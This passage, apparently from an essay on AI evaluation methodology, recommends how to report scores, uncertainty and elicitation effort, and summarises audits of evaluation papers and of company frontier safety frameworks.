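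An evaluation report should give the counts of failures beside the score, separately for each model. In the example with 1,000 questions, it should give "620 of 1,000 correct and 80 unreadable; in a random check of 100 failures, 10 were grading errors" instead of only "62%". A reader can then calculate the range of 63.7% to 75.2%, or reject one of its assumptions and calculate a different range. If the evaluator corrects the score, the report should also give the uncorrected score, the correction method and the number of human-marked responses behind it.

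When a model judges the answers, Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing how the judge responds to deliberately altered answers and reporting the scores with and without the judge side by side. The report should say which kinds of variation the error bars include, since intervals based only on repeated runs leave out variation from the choice of questions. A claim about the most a model can do should also state the largest budget tried and whether the score was still rising at that budget. For example, the report should say "The model solved none of the 50 tasks with up to 10 million tokens each," which others can test, rather than "The model can't do these tasks," which goes beyond the evidence.

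### What papers and companies report

Few publications come close to this. Gringras and Salahshoor used language models to examine 18,574 papers, dated from January 2022 to April 2026, that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could extract, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Among full texts covering models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% included whether it was on. In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusion was about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

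The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best model available at the time, using Epoch AI's capability index. The median gap was 10.45 points, a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most evaluation dates had to be estimated, usually as 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed in the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates are too late or researchers careful enough to report the date also test newer models, so the finding that tested models lagged is more reliable than the size of the gap. The audit can't show that any paper's result would have changed with a better model or different settings.

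Benchmark developers also often leave out uncertainty. According to Messing, SWE-bench and tau-bench report scores without uncertainty intervals, and several other benchmarks report only the variation between repeated runs.

Company safety frameworks describe how a developer will test for and respond to severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria. One criterion was how well a framework supports the claim that its elicitation is thorough enough to match what a real attacker could do. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% each, and five companies 0%. No company scored above 50% on accounting for how improvements made after training affect a capability assessment. None of the 12 frameworks included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

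These scores measure what companies had promised in writing by 2025, and a company may test more thoroughly than its framework requires. But an outsider who reads that a model lacks a dangerous capability can't tell how hard the company looked for it unless the company describes its search.
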